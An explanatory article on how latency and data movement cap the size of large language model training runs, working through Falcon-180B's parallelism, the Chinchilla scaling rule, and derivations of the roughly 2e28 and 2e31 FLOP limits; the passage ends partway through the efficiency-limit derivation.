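# Latency and data-movement limits on the largest feasible training run

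## What limits the size of a training run: background

A large language model is a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training is the long calculation that sets those parameters. The model processes trillions of tokens, and after each batch the training algorithm adjusts each parameter slightly to improve the predictions. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating point operations (FLOP), which are mostly multiplications and additions. The largest runs need so many operations that developers split the work among thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips built for this kind of arithmetic.

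A developer who wants a much larger run in the same number of months needs more chips or faster ones. Up to a point, doubling the number of chips nearly doubles the work done. Beyond that point, the chips spend more time moving data than computing. In still larger runs, there isn't enough time for all the corrections to the model, called gradient steps, because each depends on the one before. Both limits depend on what happens within a single gradient step.

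### One gradient step

*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an online guide to training on GPU clusters, divides a training step on a single chip into three parts: a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. Training on many chips adds a fourth part, an exchange of gradients before the update. Falcon-180B, a 180-billion-parameter model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, is a good example because its developers published the details in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023).

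In the forward pass, Falcon turns each token into a list of 14,848 numbers and sends the list through 80 layers. Each layer consists mainly of matrices of parameters. The chip multiplies the list by these matrices and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces a prediction of the next token, and a number called the loss measures how far the prediction was from the token that followed.

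The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first. It calculates the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each parameter were increased slightly on its own. For every matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass performs two. One gives the gradient for the layer's parameters, and the other gives the gradient for the layer's inputs. The backward computation for the preceding layer can't start until this second gradient is available.

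The chips then add up the gradients from all tokens in the batch, in an exchange called an all-reduce, and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into corrections) updates the parameters. When Falcon was trained, each chip received the summed gradients for its own share of the parameters, updated that share and sent the new values to the other chips. The next forward pass could not begin until these steps were finished.

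Falcon's full batch was 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. At that size, training on 3.5 trillion tokens would take about 830,000 gradient steps. The actual number was slightly higher because the developers started with smaller batches. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* gives 4 to 60 million tokens per batch as the usual range for recent models.

Some of this work can run in parallel. The training text is known in advance, so the model can process all the tokens of a batch at once, and several chips can each take a slice of the same matrix. Other work must run in sequence. A token cannot enter layer 41 before it has left layer 40, and step 1,001 cannot start without the parameters that step 1,000 produced. Falcon's training run took 830,000 steps, each with 80 layers forward and 80 back, which makes more than 130 million sequential layer passes. Adding chips cannot reduce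 that number. A larger batch means fewer steps for the same text, but the saving becomes small beyond the critical batch size.

### Dividing the work among chips

Falcon was too large to train on one chip. Training took 20 bytes of memory per parameter, including gradients and optimizer state, or 3,600 gigabytes for one copy of the model. Each of the Nvidia A100 GPUs used had 40 gigabytes. The work can be divided among GPUs in four ways.

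In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a different part of the batch. The copies compute gradients separately and exchange them once per step. Falcon was trained with 64 copies, each processing 32 of the 2,048 sequences in a batch.

With tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix. Each chip multiplies its own slice, and the chips have to combine their partial results within every layer before the calculation can continue. Falcon's training run split each matrix across eight GPUs in the same node, where the links between GPUs are fast.

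Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different chips. Falcon, for example, had eight stages of ten layers each. If the whole batch went through in one piece, only one stage would be busy at a time, and every chip would be idle for seven eighths of the step. Developers therefore split the batch into micro-batches that follow each other through the stages. With 32 micro-batches, the idle share falls to about 18%.

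The last method, expert parallelism, applies only to sparse models, in which a layer contains many alternative blocks called experts and each token passes through one or a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, and the tokens travel to them and back in each layer. Falcon is a dense model, so expert parallelism did not apply to it.

The degrees multiply, so Falcon ran on 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), the source of both limits, argues that the list of four methods is complete, because a single matrix multiplication allows only data and tensor parallelism, and any other method must assign different multiplications to different chips. The paper also explains that large runs combine the methods to reduce traffic. Each method's traffic grows at most in proportion to its own degree, while the size of the cluster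 is the product of all the degrees, so four moderate degrees cause less traffic than one extreme degree.

The methods also differ in whether computation has to wait for their communication. According to *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, the gradient exchange in data parallelism can overlap with the rest of the backward pass because no later layer calculation depends on it. In tensor parallelism, the next multiplication cannot start until the exchange finishes.

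### Latency and bandwidth

The time a message takes depends on latency and bandwidth. Latency is the delay that remains however short the message is, and bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second once the transfer is under way. Bandwidth mostly determines the time for a long message, while latency mostly determines the time for a very short one. The figures below, from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, mix two generations of Nvidia chips (the A100 and its successor, the H100) and are useful only for orders of magnitude. NVLink is Nvidia's link between GPUs in the same node, and InfiniBand is a common network between nodes.

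| Operation or link | Latency | Bandwidth per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication on one GPU | at least 4.5 microseconds | |
| GPU and its own main memory | | 3,350 gigabytes per second |
| NVLink, within a node of 8 GPUs | about 10 microseconds for an all-reduce | about 600 gigabytes per second, both directions together |
| InfiniBand, between nodes | about 1 microsecond for a single message | about 50 gigabytes per second, both directions together |

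Bandwidth, rather than latency, determined how long Falcon's gradient exchange took. Each GPU held one sixty-fourth of a copy of the model, about 2.8 billion parameters or 5.6 gigabytes at two bytes each, and in an all-reduce a chip has to receive roughly twice the data it contributes. Falcon's network, slower than the one in the table, gave each GPU 50 gigabits per second. At that speed, receiving the 11 gigabytes takes about 1.8 seconds, so a few microseconds of latency are negligible. The arithmetic of the same step takes longer, about 3.5 seconds at an A100's peak speed. This is consistent with Almazrouei and colleagues' report that bandwidth had only a limited effect on overall speed. The network had a greater effect on the short messages between pipeline stages, where latency was the main bottleneck.

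Suppose the developers had doubled the number of copies to 128 and kept the batch the same. Each chip would have had half as many tokens to process, so the arithmetic time would have fallen to about 1.8 seconds. The exchange would still have taken 1.8 seconds, because the size of the gradient would not have changed. After another doubling, the exchange would have taken longer than the arithmetic. A larger batch would restore the balance, as long as it stayed below the critical size.

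Money can buy a way around a shortage of bandwidth, at least for a while. More GPUs bring more links with them, and although each chip then works less efficiently, the cluster as a whole still gets faster. Latency is different. Once a run consists of nothing but unavoidable delays in sequence, another million chips do not make it finish any sooner. Present runs are far from that state, since a typical multiplication on one GPU takes 1 to 10 milliseconds, hundreds of times the minimum. But latency is also the property of the hardware that has improved least since 2017, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a plain-language account of the same study. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in computing for AI, and Erdil worked there.)

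### How much computation a model needs

The anatomy of a step gives the size of a run almost directly. In the forward pass each token meets each parameter of a dense model once, in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass doubles that number and adds it on top. Each token therefore costs about 6 FLOP per parameter, and a model of N parameters trained on D tokens needs

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

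For Falcon, the formula gives 6 × 180 billion parameters × 3.5 trillion tokens, or 3.78e24 FLOP (3.78 × 10^24), close to the 3.76e24 converted from the developers' published figure. The formula leaves out some smaller operations, such as comparing tokens with one another in attention, which takes relatively little compute while sequences are short relative to the width of the layers. For a sparse model, the parameter count includes only the parameters that a token passes through.

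A given amount of computation can be used to train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) looked for the best division. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted curves to the losses in three different ways. All three gave roughly the same result, that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion as compute increases. Earlier work had recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. To test their result, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks.

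Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has become the usual rule of thumb. With D = 20N the formula turns into

C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP.

A hundred times more computation thus means ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. If the batch size stays the same, the run must also take ten times as many gradient steps in the same number of months. The latency and data-movement limits both depend on this relation.

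*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes the constant ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter to the empirical finding that loss falls at about the same rate with more parameters as with more data. If the two rates differed, the best ratio would change as models grow. The value of 20 is an empirical calibration, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and does not follow cleanly from the fitted curves. Chinchilla's training took about 6e23 FLOP, and the latency and data-movement limits are tens of thousands to tens of millions of times higher, so applying the rule at that scale is a large extrapolation.

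Developers also often depart from the Chinchilla rule on purpose, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. Falcon kept to the rule, with 19 tokens per parameter, but Meta trained Llama 3 70B on a reported 15 trillion tokens, which *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) puts at over ten times the Chinchilla amount. For the same total computation and batch size, a smaller model trained for longer needs more gradient steps than a compute-optimal one, which worsens the problem that steps must run in sequence.

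### Why a run cannot simply last longer

Latency and data movement would matter much less if a training run could last indefinitely, because a modest cluster could train any model that fits in its memory by running for decades. But a run that lasts too long is overtaken by runs that start later on better hardware. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated the best duration for a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline, assuming that the computing power a dollar buys grows at a rate g per year. Starting earlier gives the run more time but worse chips, and the total computation done by the deadline is largest when the run lasts 1/g years. With their estimate of g = 0.281 for hardware alone, that is about 3.6 years. Better algorithms, which a later run can also use, raise the rate to 0.82 and shorten the best duration to 1.2 years. If budgets also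 grow and the developer cannot add chips midway, the best duration drops to 6.5 months.

A later estimate of the economic maximum by Epoch AI, using newer growth rates, has a median of 8.6 months and a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. In its account of the data movement study, Epoch AI observes that actual runs rarely exceed six months, since the hardware and software may be obsolete by the end and no developer wants to release a model that is already out of date. Run length has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. On that trend, runs would reach the economic maximum around 2027, and further growth in compute would have to come from the chips.

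Chips have always contributed more than duration to the growth of training runs. The first Transformer, the 2017 model whose design nearly all language models still follow, trained on 8 GPUs for 12 hours. Llama 3.1 405B trained on around 16,000 GPUs for about two months. The duration rose about 120-fold and the number of chips about 2,000-fold, and each chip also became much faster.

### The two limits

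Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run can be if it may last up to three months. Their efficiency limit is the size beyond which data movement reduces utilization to less than 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For dense models on H100 GPUs, they estimated this limit at about 2e28 FLOP, which corresponds to a model of about 13 trillion parameters by the formula above. A developer can exceed the limit by paying for chips that are idle more of the time.

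The latency limit is the size at which the shortest possible steps, run one after another, take the full three months. It is about 2e31 FLOP, or 400 trillion parameters, and adding chips does not raise it. When the study appeared in 2024, the largest known run had used about 5e25 FLOP, a four-hundredth of the data-movement limit of about 2e28 FLOP. By the study's own estimate, both limits are accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude, because small changes in the assumed batch size, number of layers or latency have a large effect on the result.

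## The latency limit, derived step by step

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived the latency limit from the shortest possible time for one gradient step and the number of steps needed to train a model of a given size.

### The shortest possible step

In the simplified model that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, each layer consists of two matrices. The layer multiplies its input by the first matrix and the result by the second, so the two multiplications must run in sequence. The backward pass has four multiplications, but the preceding layer has to wait only for the two that compute the gradient of the layer's inputs. The chips can do the other two when they would otherwise be idle. Each layer therefore adds four multiplications to the chain, two forward and two back.

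Adding tokens to a batch does not lengthen this chain. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of a 96-layer model and a text of 32,768 tokens. In training, the forward pass takes 96 sequential steps, one per layer. When the trained model generates a text of the same length, one token at a time, it takes 96 × 32,768 sequential steps, or about 3.1 million.

Splitting a multiplication among more chips makes it faster, but only down to a minimum. Each GPU needs some time to start and finish even a tiny calculation, and the chips then have to combine their partial results. If t stands for this minimum and L for the number of layers, then

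time per step ≥ 4 × L × t.

With 120 layers, a step has 480 multiplications that take at least 9 microseconds each, so it takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. The formula leaves out the exchange of gradients between copies of the model because it adds only about two network delays per step.

For comparison, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates 6.2 seconds per step for a run like that of Meta's Llama, about 1,400 times the minimum. Most of that time goes to work that more chips could speed up.

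### From steps to parameters and FLOP

With the Chinchilla rule's 20N tokens and a batch of B tokens, a run takes 20N / B steps. A run of duration T can finish only if

(20N / B) × 4 × L × t ≤ T,

and solving for N gives the largest model:

N ≤ (T × B) / (80 × L × t).

The 80 is the product of the 20 tokens per parameter and the four multiplications per layer.

Epoch AI's account of the study gives an example with a duration of three months, a batch of 4 million tokens (the size used for GPT-3 and Falcon), 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. Three months are about 7.9 million seconds, so the numerator is 3.16e13. The denominator is 80 × 120 × 0.000009, or 0.0864. The largest model therefore has 365 trillion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. Training it takes 120N² = 1.6e31 FLOP, rounded to 2e31. The paper assumes 100 layers and gets 440 trillion parameters and 2.3e31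 FLOP, which round to the same values.

Such a run would consist of 1.8 billion steps of 4.3 milliseconds each, compared with Falcon's 830,000 steps. The time available for each step shrinks as runs grow. With the same batch size and duration, a compute-optimal run has 1.7 seconds per step at 1e26 FLOP, 0.17 seconds at 1e28 FLOP, and 17 milliseconds at 1e30 FLOP.

The formula doesn't include the number of chips, but completing 1.6e31 FLOP in three months takes 2e24 FLOP per second, the combined peak speed of about a billion H100s calculating with 8-bit numbers. In a run this close to the limit, the chips would be idle much of the time. If they are to stay busy, latency becomes a constraint at about 3e30 FLOP, a ninth of the paper's figure before rounding.

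### Where the 9 microseconds come from

Half of the 9 microseconds comes from a measurement. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed matrix multiplications of different sizes on an A100 with cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library for this purpose. For large matrices, the time grew with the cube of the matrix dimension, as expected when arithmetic takes up most of the time. For smaller ones, it grew linearly, probably because parts of the GPU were idle. Below a certain size, it stayed at about 4.5 microseconds.

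The other half is an assumed network latency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reason that an optimized all-reduce also takes a few microseconds, so they set the total at 9 microseconds. This is slightly optimistic by their own figures, since they put an all-reduce among the eight GPUs of a node at about 10 microseconds. Adding that to the measured 4.5 would give 14.5 microseconds and lower the limit to about 6e30 FLOP.

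Keeping whole matrices on single chips would not avoid the network delay, because no single GPU can hold a model of this size. Most layers involve communication whether developers spread the layers or the matrices over many GPUs, or let each GPU fetch a layer's parameters from others when it needs them. For the same reason, better software on the GPU would have only a modest effect. Even if it removed the 4.5 microseconds of calculation time, the network delay would remain, and the limit would rise by a factor of four.

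### How much the limit depends on each number

Inserting the largest N into C = 120N² gives the limit in FLOP:

C ≤ (3/160) × [(T × B) / (L × t)]².

The limit therefore grows with the square of duration and of batch size, and falls with the square of depth and of latency. The table starts from the worked example, whose unrounded limit is 1.6e31 FLOP, and changes one number at a time.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Limit if halved (FLOP) | Limit if tripled (FLOP) |
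|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 3 months | 4e30 | 1.4e32 |
| Batch size | 4 million tokens | 4e30 | 1.4e32 |
| Layers | 120 | 6e31 | 2e30 |
| Minimum time per multiplication | 9 microseconds | 6e31 | 2e30 |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 3e31 | 5e30 |

The last row changes less than the others because latency caps the number of steps, and therefore the number of tokens, but doesn't directly cap the width of the matrices. In this example, the cap is 7.3 quadrillion tokens. A developer who halves the tokens per parameter can train a model twice as large on the same tokens, which doubles the compute. In principle, a run could exceed any latency limit by training an ever wider model on too little data. Epoch AI considers this an implausible way around the limit, because the extra compute would improve the model less than it does under the Chinchilla rule.

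Batch size and depth also increase as models grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect, on theoretical grounds, that the usable batch will grow roughly as C^(1/6). For depth, they fitted a curve to the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained and found that the number of layers grew as N^0.27, or about C^0.135. The formula depends only on the ratio of batch size to layers, so the two trends nearly cancel. That is the justification for using a batch of 4 million tokens and 100 or 120 layers at a scale where neither is realistic.

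They don't cancel completely. If α is the difference between the two exponents, the limit becomes

C_limit = C_ref × (C_fixed / C_ref)^(1 / (1 − 2α)).

Here C_ref is the size of a reference run, 3e23 FLOP, for which the paper assumes a batch of 4 million tokens and a model with 100 layers. C_fixed is the limit if batch size and depth stay at those values, 2.3e31 FLOP. The exponents above give an α of about 0.03 and a limit of about 7e31 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's reported value for its main assumptions. A run of that size would use a batch of about 100 million tokens and a model with more than 1,300 layers.

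A small change in α has a large effect because a larger run permits a larger batch, which in turn permits a still larger run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported much faster growth in batch size, which implies an α of about 0.2 and raises the limit to 3e36 FLOP. A run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year, so latency would no longer matter in practice.

### A second estimate

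Jaime Sevilla and others at Epoch AI published their own estimate in August 2024 in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study of four possible obstacles to larger training runs. Its latency chapter follows Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's argument, so it isn't independent evidence for the limit. But it uses different inputs: a batch of 60 million tokens, the size rumoured for GPT-4, and a run of nine months.

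This estimate assumes eight sequential multiplications per layer. Sevilla and his co-authors count two for attention and two for the rest of the layer, then double the total for the backward pass. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count only four because attention can run in parallel with the rest of the layer, as it does in some models but not in standard ones.

For a group of GPUs within one node, Epoch AI's 2030 study adds 9.2 microseconds of communication to the 4.5 measured on the A100. The figure of 9.2 comes from the documented delays of NCCL, Nvidia's software for exchanges between GPUs: a base delay of 6.8 microseconds plus four short hops of 0.6 microseconds. Eight multiplications of 13.7 microseconds make 110 microseconds per layer. Depth follows the same curve as before, here written as L = 0.088 × N^0.27. With a latency per layer of t_layer, the condition becomes

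N ≤ [(T × B) / (20 × t_layer × 0.088)]^(1/1.27).

For nine months, 60 million tokens and 110 microseconds, this gives 716 trillion parameters and 6e31 FLOP, which matches the published result. The model would have about 900 layers.

Larger runs need groups of GPUs that extend over many nodes. NCCL then combines the partial results in a tree: nodes first add up their results in pairs, then the pairs combine theirs, and so on. Doubling the number of nodes adds one level to the tree, so the delay grows with the logarithm of that number. For M nodes with n participating GPUs in each, the study puts the time for one multiplication and its all-reduce at

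7.4 + 2 × (0.6 × n + 5 × log₂ M) microseconds.

The study's example is a cluster of 300 million H100s in which 2,000 GPUs share each matrix. They split it in two dimensions, so each exchange involves only one row or column of about 45 GPUs, spread over 16 nodes. The formula gives about 50 microseconds per multiplication, or 400 per layer, which limits the run to 8e30 FLOP. The main text uses a base delay of 7.4 microseconds, but a footnote uses 11.3 (6.8 for communication and 4.5 for the multiplication). With the footnote's value, one multiplication takes about 55 microseconds and the limit is 7e30 FLOP, the published figure.

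| | Epoch AI's worked example | Epoch AI's 2030 study, within a node | The same, between nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 3 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Batch size | 4 million tokens | 60 million tokens | 60 million tokens |
| Layers | 120 | about 900 | about 670 |
| Multiplications in sequence per layer | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Minimum time per multiplication | 9 microseconds | 13.7 microseconds | about 55 microseconds |
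| Largest model | 365 trillion parameters | 716 trillion parameters | about 240 trillion parameters |
| Limit | 2e31 FLOP | 6e31 FLOP | 7e30 FLOP |

The results are close mostly because large differences offset one another. Compared with the worked example, the estimate within a node uses three times the duration and 15 times the batch size, which would allow a model 45 times as large. Its greater depth and longer delay per layer reduce that by a factor of about 23, leaving a model twice as large and a run four times as large.

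Changing a single input in the worked example can give a very different limit. With 55 microseconds per multiplication, the limit falls to about 4e29 FLOP. With 60 million tokens instead, it rises to nearly 4e33. Neither figure is a forecast, and the second doesn't account for the greater depth of larger models. But this spread of four orders of magnitude is a better guide to the uncertainty than the agreement between the published figures. Epoch AI's 2030 study gives an 80% range of 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP for its own version of the limit, after allowing the batch to grow with the model.

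The two analyses have only one real disagreement about hardware, which is how to treat the all-reduce. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a delay that doesn't depend on the number of participants, which a mesh with direct links between nodes could provide in principle. The 2030 study assumes the tree that Nvidia's software builds today, and mentions the mesh as a possible remedy that would make the data-centre network more complex. At the scale in question, nobody has built either the mesh or a cluster that runs the current software. The study's appendix also counts only four exchanges per layer, one for each half of the layer in each direction, whereas its main text counts eight. With four, the limit between nodes would be about 2e31 FLOP.

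### Physical constraints and current practice

Some delay is unavoidable because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, signals cover about 200 metres per microsecond. If the network accounts for 4.5 of the 9 microseconds, GPUs that share a matrix can be at most 900 metres apart. A compact group of chips could have less delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph regard 0.9 microseconds per multiplication as a generous lower bound for anything resembling present technology, since reading from a GPU's own memory already takes a good part of that time. Reducing the 9 microseconds to 0.9 would raise the limit a hundredfold, to about 2e33 FLOP.

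The calculations logically have to happen in this order only under the standard training method. Epoch AI restricts its claim to training that does not "compromise the logical integrity of stochastic gradient descent", the method of repeatedly correcting parameters using gradients from batches of data. The same formula would not apply to a method that let chips work with outdated parameters, although that method might produce a worse model for the same compute.

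The remaining inputs reflect current practice. Developers choose the number of layers, and there is little research on how shallow a large model can be without losing quality. The three-month duration is an economic choice. The usable batch size depends on how noisy the gradients are, which has to be measured. Epoch AI's 2030 study checked whether a developer facing the latency limit would do better with fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio. It found only small improvements in the loss and kept the ratio at 20.

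Engineers can also reduce delays that come from software. Meta modified NCCL to train Llama 3.1 and, according to Epoch AI, claims to have saved tens of microseconds per communication, more than the whole 9 microseconds in the worked example. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports a related problem in the training of Apertus, a language model developed on a Swiss supercomputer. At large GPU counts, the fixed delays of many small exchanges added up and slowed the run, even when there was enough bandwidth. The engineers merged small gradient exchanges into fewer, larger ones. This works for gradients because the exchanges don't depend on each other's results. It would not shorten the chain of layers, where each multiplication needs the output of the one before.

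The derivation leaves out several things that would slow a real run, such as failed chips and the small operations between multiplications. If the inputs are right, a step of standard training therefore takes at least 4 × L × t, and the limit is an upper bound. The algebra can't establish how close a run could get to that bound, or what the values of the inputs are.

Simulation doesn't settle them either, because the user enters the latency. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* demonstrates this with the GTX 580, the GPU on which researchers trained the image-recognition model AlexNet in 2012. Epoch AI had to guess the GPU's delays, at 22.5 microseconds for a multiplication and 5 microseconds for the network, and labelled both values speculative. Using them in the worked example's formula gives a latency limit of about 1.7e30 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for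 9 microseconds.

Testing the limit fully would require a cluster far larger than any that exists, but researchers could measure the minimum step time on a much smaller one. They could take a small model with many layers, keep the batch size fixed, and add GPUs until the step time stops falling. If it levels off well above 4 × L × 9 microseconds, the published limit is too high for current hardware. A minimum step time twice that long would cut the limit to a quarter of its published value.

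## The efficiency limit, derived from memory and network bandwidth

As training runs grow, data movement slows them long before latency makes them impossible, because each GPU has less work to do per gradient step. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with ten times the parameters needs a hundred times as many GPUs to finish in the same three months. But if the batch size stays the same, each gradient step contains only ten times as much arithmetic, so each GPU does a tenth as much work per step. Its share of every matrix multiplication shrinks, and smaller multiplications require more data movement per arithmetic operation.

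### Arithmetic intensity

A GPU keeps a model's parameters in main memory and must load them into the processor before multiplying them. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a calculation performs for each byte it moves. Multiplying two d×d matrices takes d³ multiply-accumulates (MACs), each of which counts as two FLOP, one multiplication and one addition. The GPU reads two matrices and writes one, so it moves 3d² numbers. Halving d reduces the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so the intensity falls by half.

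Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate the intensity that an H100 needs. At 8-bit precision, where each number takes up one byte, the chip can perform about 1e15 MACs per second, and its memory can deliver 3.35e12 bytes per second. The ratio is 299 MACs per byte. When the chip multiplies an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix, arithmetic and memory access take equally long if

1/M + 1/K + 1/N = 1/299.

For square matrices, each side must therefore be about 896. With sides of 448, the chip can't exceed half its peak speed. The formula assumes that the chip reads each number from main memory only once, which real chips don't quite achieve.

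The shape of the pieces matters as well as their size. The table shows the multiplication of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, divided among different numbers of H100s.

| Number of pieces | Size of each piece | MACs per byte | Highest possible share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 × 8,192 × 8,192 | 2,731 | 100% |
| 512, cut along all three dimensions | 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 | 341 | 100% |
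| 4,096, cut along all three dimensions | 512 × 512 × 512 | 171 | 57% |
| 512, cut along one dimension | 8,192 × 8,192 × 16 | 16 | 5% |

When a matrix multiplication is split into a given number of pieces, cube-shaped pieces need the least data. In training, one of the three dimensions is the number of tokens, and the other two are the sides of the weight matrix. Data parallelism splits the token dimension and tensor parallelism splits the weight dimensions, so getting close to a cube requires combining them.

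Weight matrices usually have thousands of rows and columns, so the number of tokens is the dimension that can be too small. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* gives 298 tokens as the minimum for an H100 at 16-bit precision. The minimum is practically the same at 8 bits because the chip calculates twice as fast and each number takes up half as many bytes. According to the chapter, a chip can usually load data while it calculates, so a multiplication takes about as long as the slower of the two. Without overlap, it would take at most twice as long.

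Falcon's training run was well above the threshold. If each micro-batch was one sequence of 2,048 tokens, each GPU multiplied matrix pieces with dimensions of about 14,848 × 7,424 × 2,048. That gives around 720 MACs per byte at 16-bit precision, compared with the roughly 100 that an A100 needs.

### Network traffic of each method

GPUs must also exchange data, and the amount depends on how the developer divides the work. The table gives Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas for how many numbers the GPUs receive in total during one gradient step. N is the number of parameters, B the batch size in tokens, L the number of layers, and n the number of parts into which the method divides the work. The width d_model is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token between layers, and d_ff is the larger width between the two matrices inside a layer.

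| Method | Numbers received per gradient step | Falcon |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2 × N × (n − 1) | 2.3e13 |
| Tensor parallelism, for large n | about 8 × B × L × √(d_model × d_ff × n) | 1.4e14 |
| Pipeline parallelism | 2 × B × d_model × (n − 1) | 8.7e11 |
| Expert parallelism | 2 × B × d_model × (L − 1) × (n − 1) / n | none |

Data parallelism moves gradients, so its traffic depends on the size of the model, not the batch size. The other methods move each token's activation vector. In a pipeline with n stages, each vector crosses n − 1 boundaries, once forward and once back. With expert parallelism, a vector can move to another GPU after every layer, and the same transfer can also move it to the next pipeline stage.

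Tensor parallelism causes by far the most traffic for its degree. The formula in the table applies when a developer cuts the matrices in both directions. Falcon's developers used only eight slices, all in one direction, so the traffic was 4 × B × L × d_model × (n − 1). This was still six times the traffic of 64-way data parallelism and 160 times that of the pipeline. Each GPU had to receive about 68 gigabytes per step for tensor parallelism, which would have taken 11 seconds over Falcon's network between nodes, compared with 3.5 seconds of arithmetic. The same transfer takes about a quarter of a second over NVLink, which is why developers usually keep tensor parallelism within a node.

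The formulas also give the best way to combine the methods. For a dense model on a large cluster, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that total traffic is lowest when the data and pipeline degrees grow with the fourth root of the number of GPUs and the tensor degree grows with the square root. Tensor parallelism can grow fastest because its traffic increases only with the square root of n. If a developer uses 10,000 times as many GPUs for the same model and batch, scaling with data parallelism alone would increase traffic 10,000-fold. Increasing data parallelism and pipeline stages tenfold each, and tensor parallelism a hundredfold, would increase traffic only about tenfold.

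How To Scale Your Model reaches a similar conclusion for the TPU v5p, one of Google's AI chips. With data parallelism alone, these chips need a batch of at least 850 tokens per chip to stay busy. For a model with an inner width of 32,768, adding tensor parallelism reduces this to about 99 tokens per chip. A batch of 850,000 tokens can therefore keep about 8,600 chips busy instead of 1,000.

The slowdown from this traffic depends on the network. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) combines timings from real GPUs with a network simulator to model the training of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on up to about 8,000 GPUs. With a network of 100 gigabits per second and many copies of the model, the gradient exchange made training up to 9.7 times slower than the ideal. At 800 gigabits per second, training speed was much closer to the ideal.

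### Idle time in the pipeline

Pipeline parallelism needs little bandwidth, but its stages have to wait for one another. In a pipeline with p stages, the last stage waits for p − 1 time slots before the first micro-batch arrives, and then works for as many slots as there are micro-batches. The backward pass is the mirror image. With m micro-batches, the idle share is therefore

(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m).

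With Falcon's eight stages and 32 micro-batches, each GPU was idle for 18% of the time. With 100 stages, 32 micro-batches would leave each GPU idle for 76% of the time, and reducing the idle time to 10% would take 891 micro-batches. If a developer split a batch of 4 million tokens among 32 copies of the model, each of the 891 micro-batches would contain only about 140 tokens, less than half of what an H100 needs to run efficiently. The GPU has to load its weights again for every micro-batch, so very small micro-batches waste memory bandwidth.

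Developers have found several ways to keep idle time low with fewer micro-batches. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes an interleaved schedule, in which each GPU holds several groups of layers instead of one continuous block. Each micro-batch passes through the pipeline several times, with less computation at each stop, so the later stages start sooner. If each Falcon GPU had held five groups of two layers instead of one group of ten, the idle share would have fallen from 18% to 4%, but pipeline traffic would have been about five times as high.

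Zero Bubble, a more recent method, postpones computing the weight gradients, which earlier stages don't need, until the GPU would otherwise be idle. The variant that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use eliminates idle time if there are at least 2p − 1 micro-batches, or 199 for 100 stages. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Zero Bubble as needing no additional peak memory, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their variant needs about twice as much as the interleaved schedule. They consider the increase negligible because large clusters have plenty of memory. The survey also covers DualPipe, which sends micro-batches through the same GPUs from both ends of the pipeline at once.

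### From the smallest pieces to the largest run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive the efficiency limit by asking how many GPUs can share a model before the pieces become too small. They give every layer its own pipeline stage, which makes L stages and requires about 2L micro-batches. Let d' be the side of the smallest square block of weights, and b' the smallest number of tokens, that a GPU can process at a time without waiting for data. The highest efficient degrees for a dense model are then

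- B / (2 × L × b') for data parallelism,
- d_model × d_ff / d'² for tensor parallelism, and
- L for pipeline parallelism.

Their product is the number of GPUs. The depth L cancels out, because more layers allow more stages, but more stages need more micro-batches and leave fewer tokens for data parallelism. What counts is the size of the multiplications within a layer. Since each layer has two matrices, N equals 2 × L × d_model × d_ff, and the result becomes

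GPUs = B × N / (4 × L × d'² × b').

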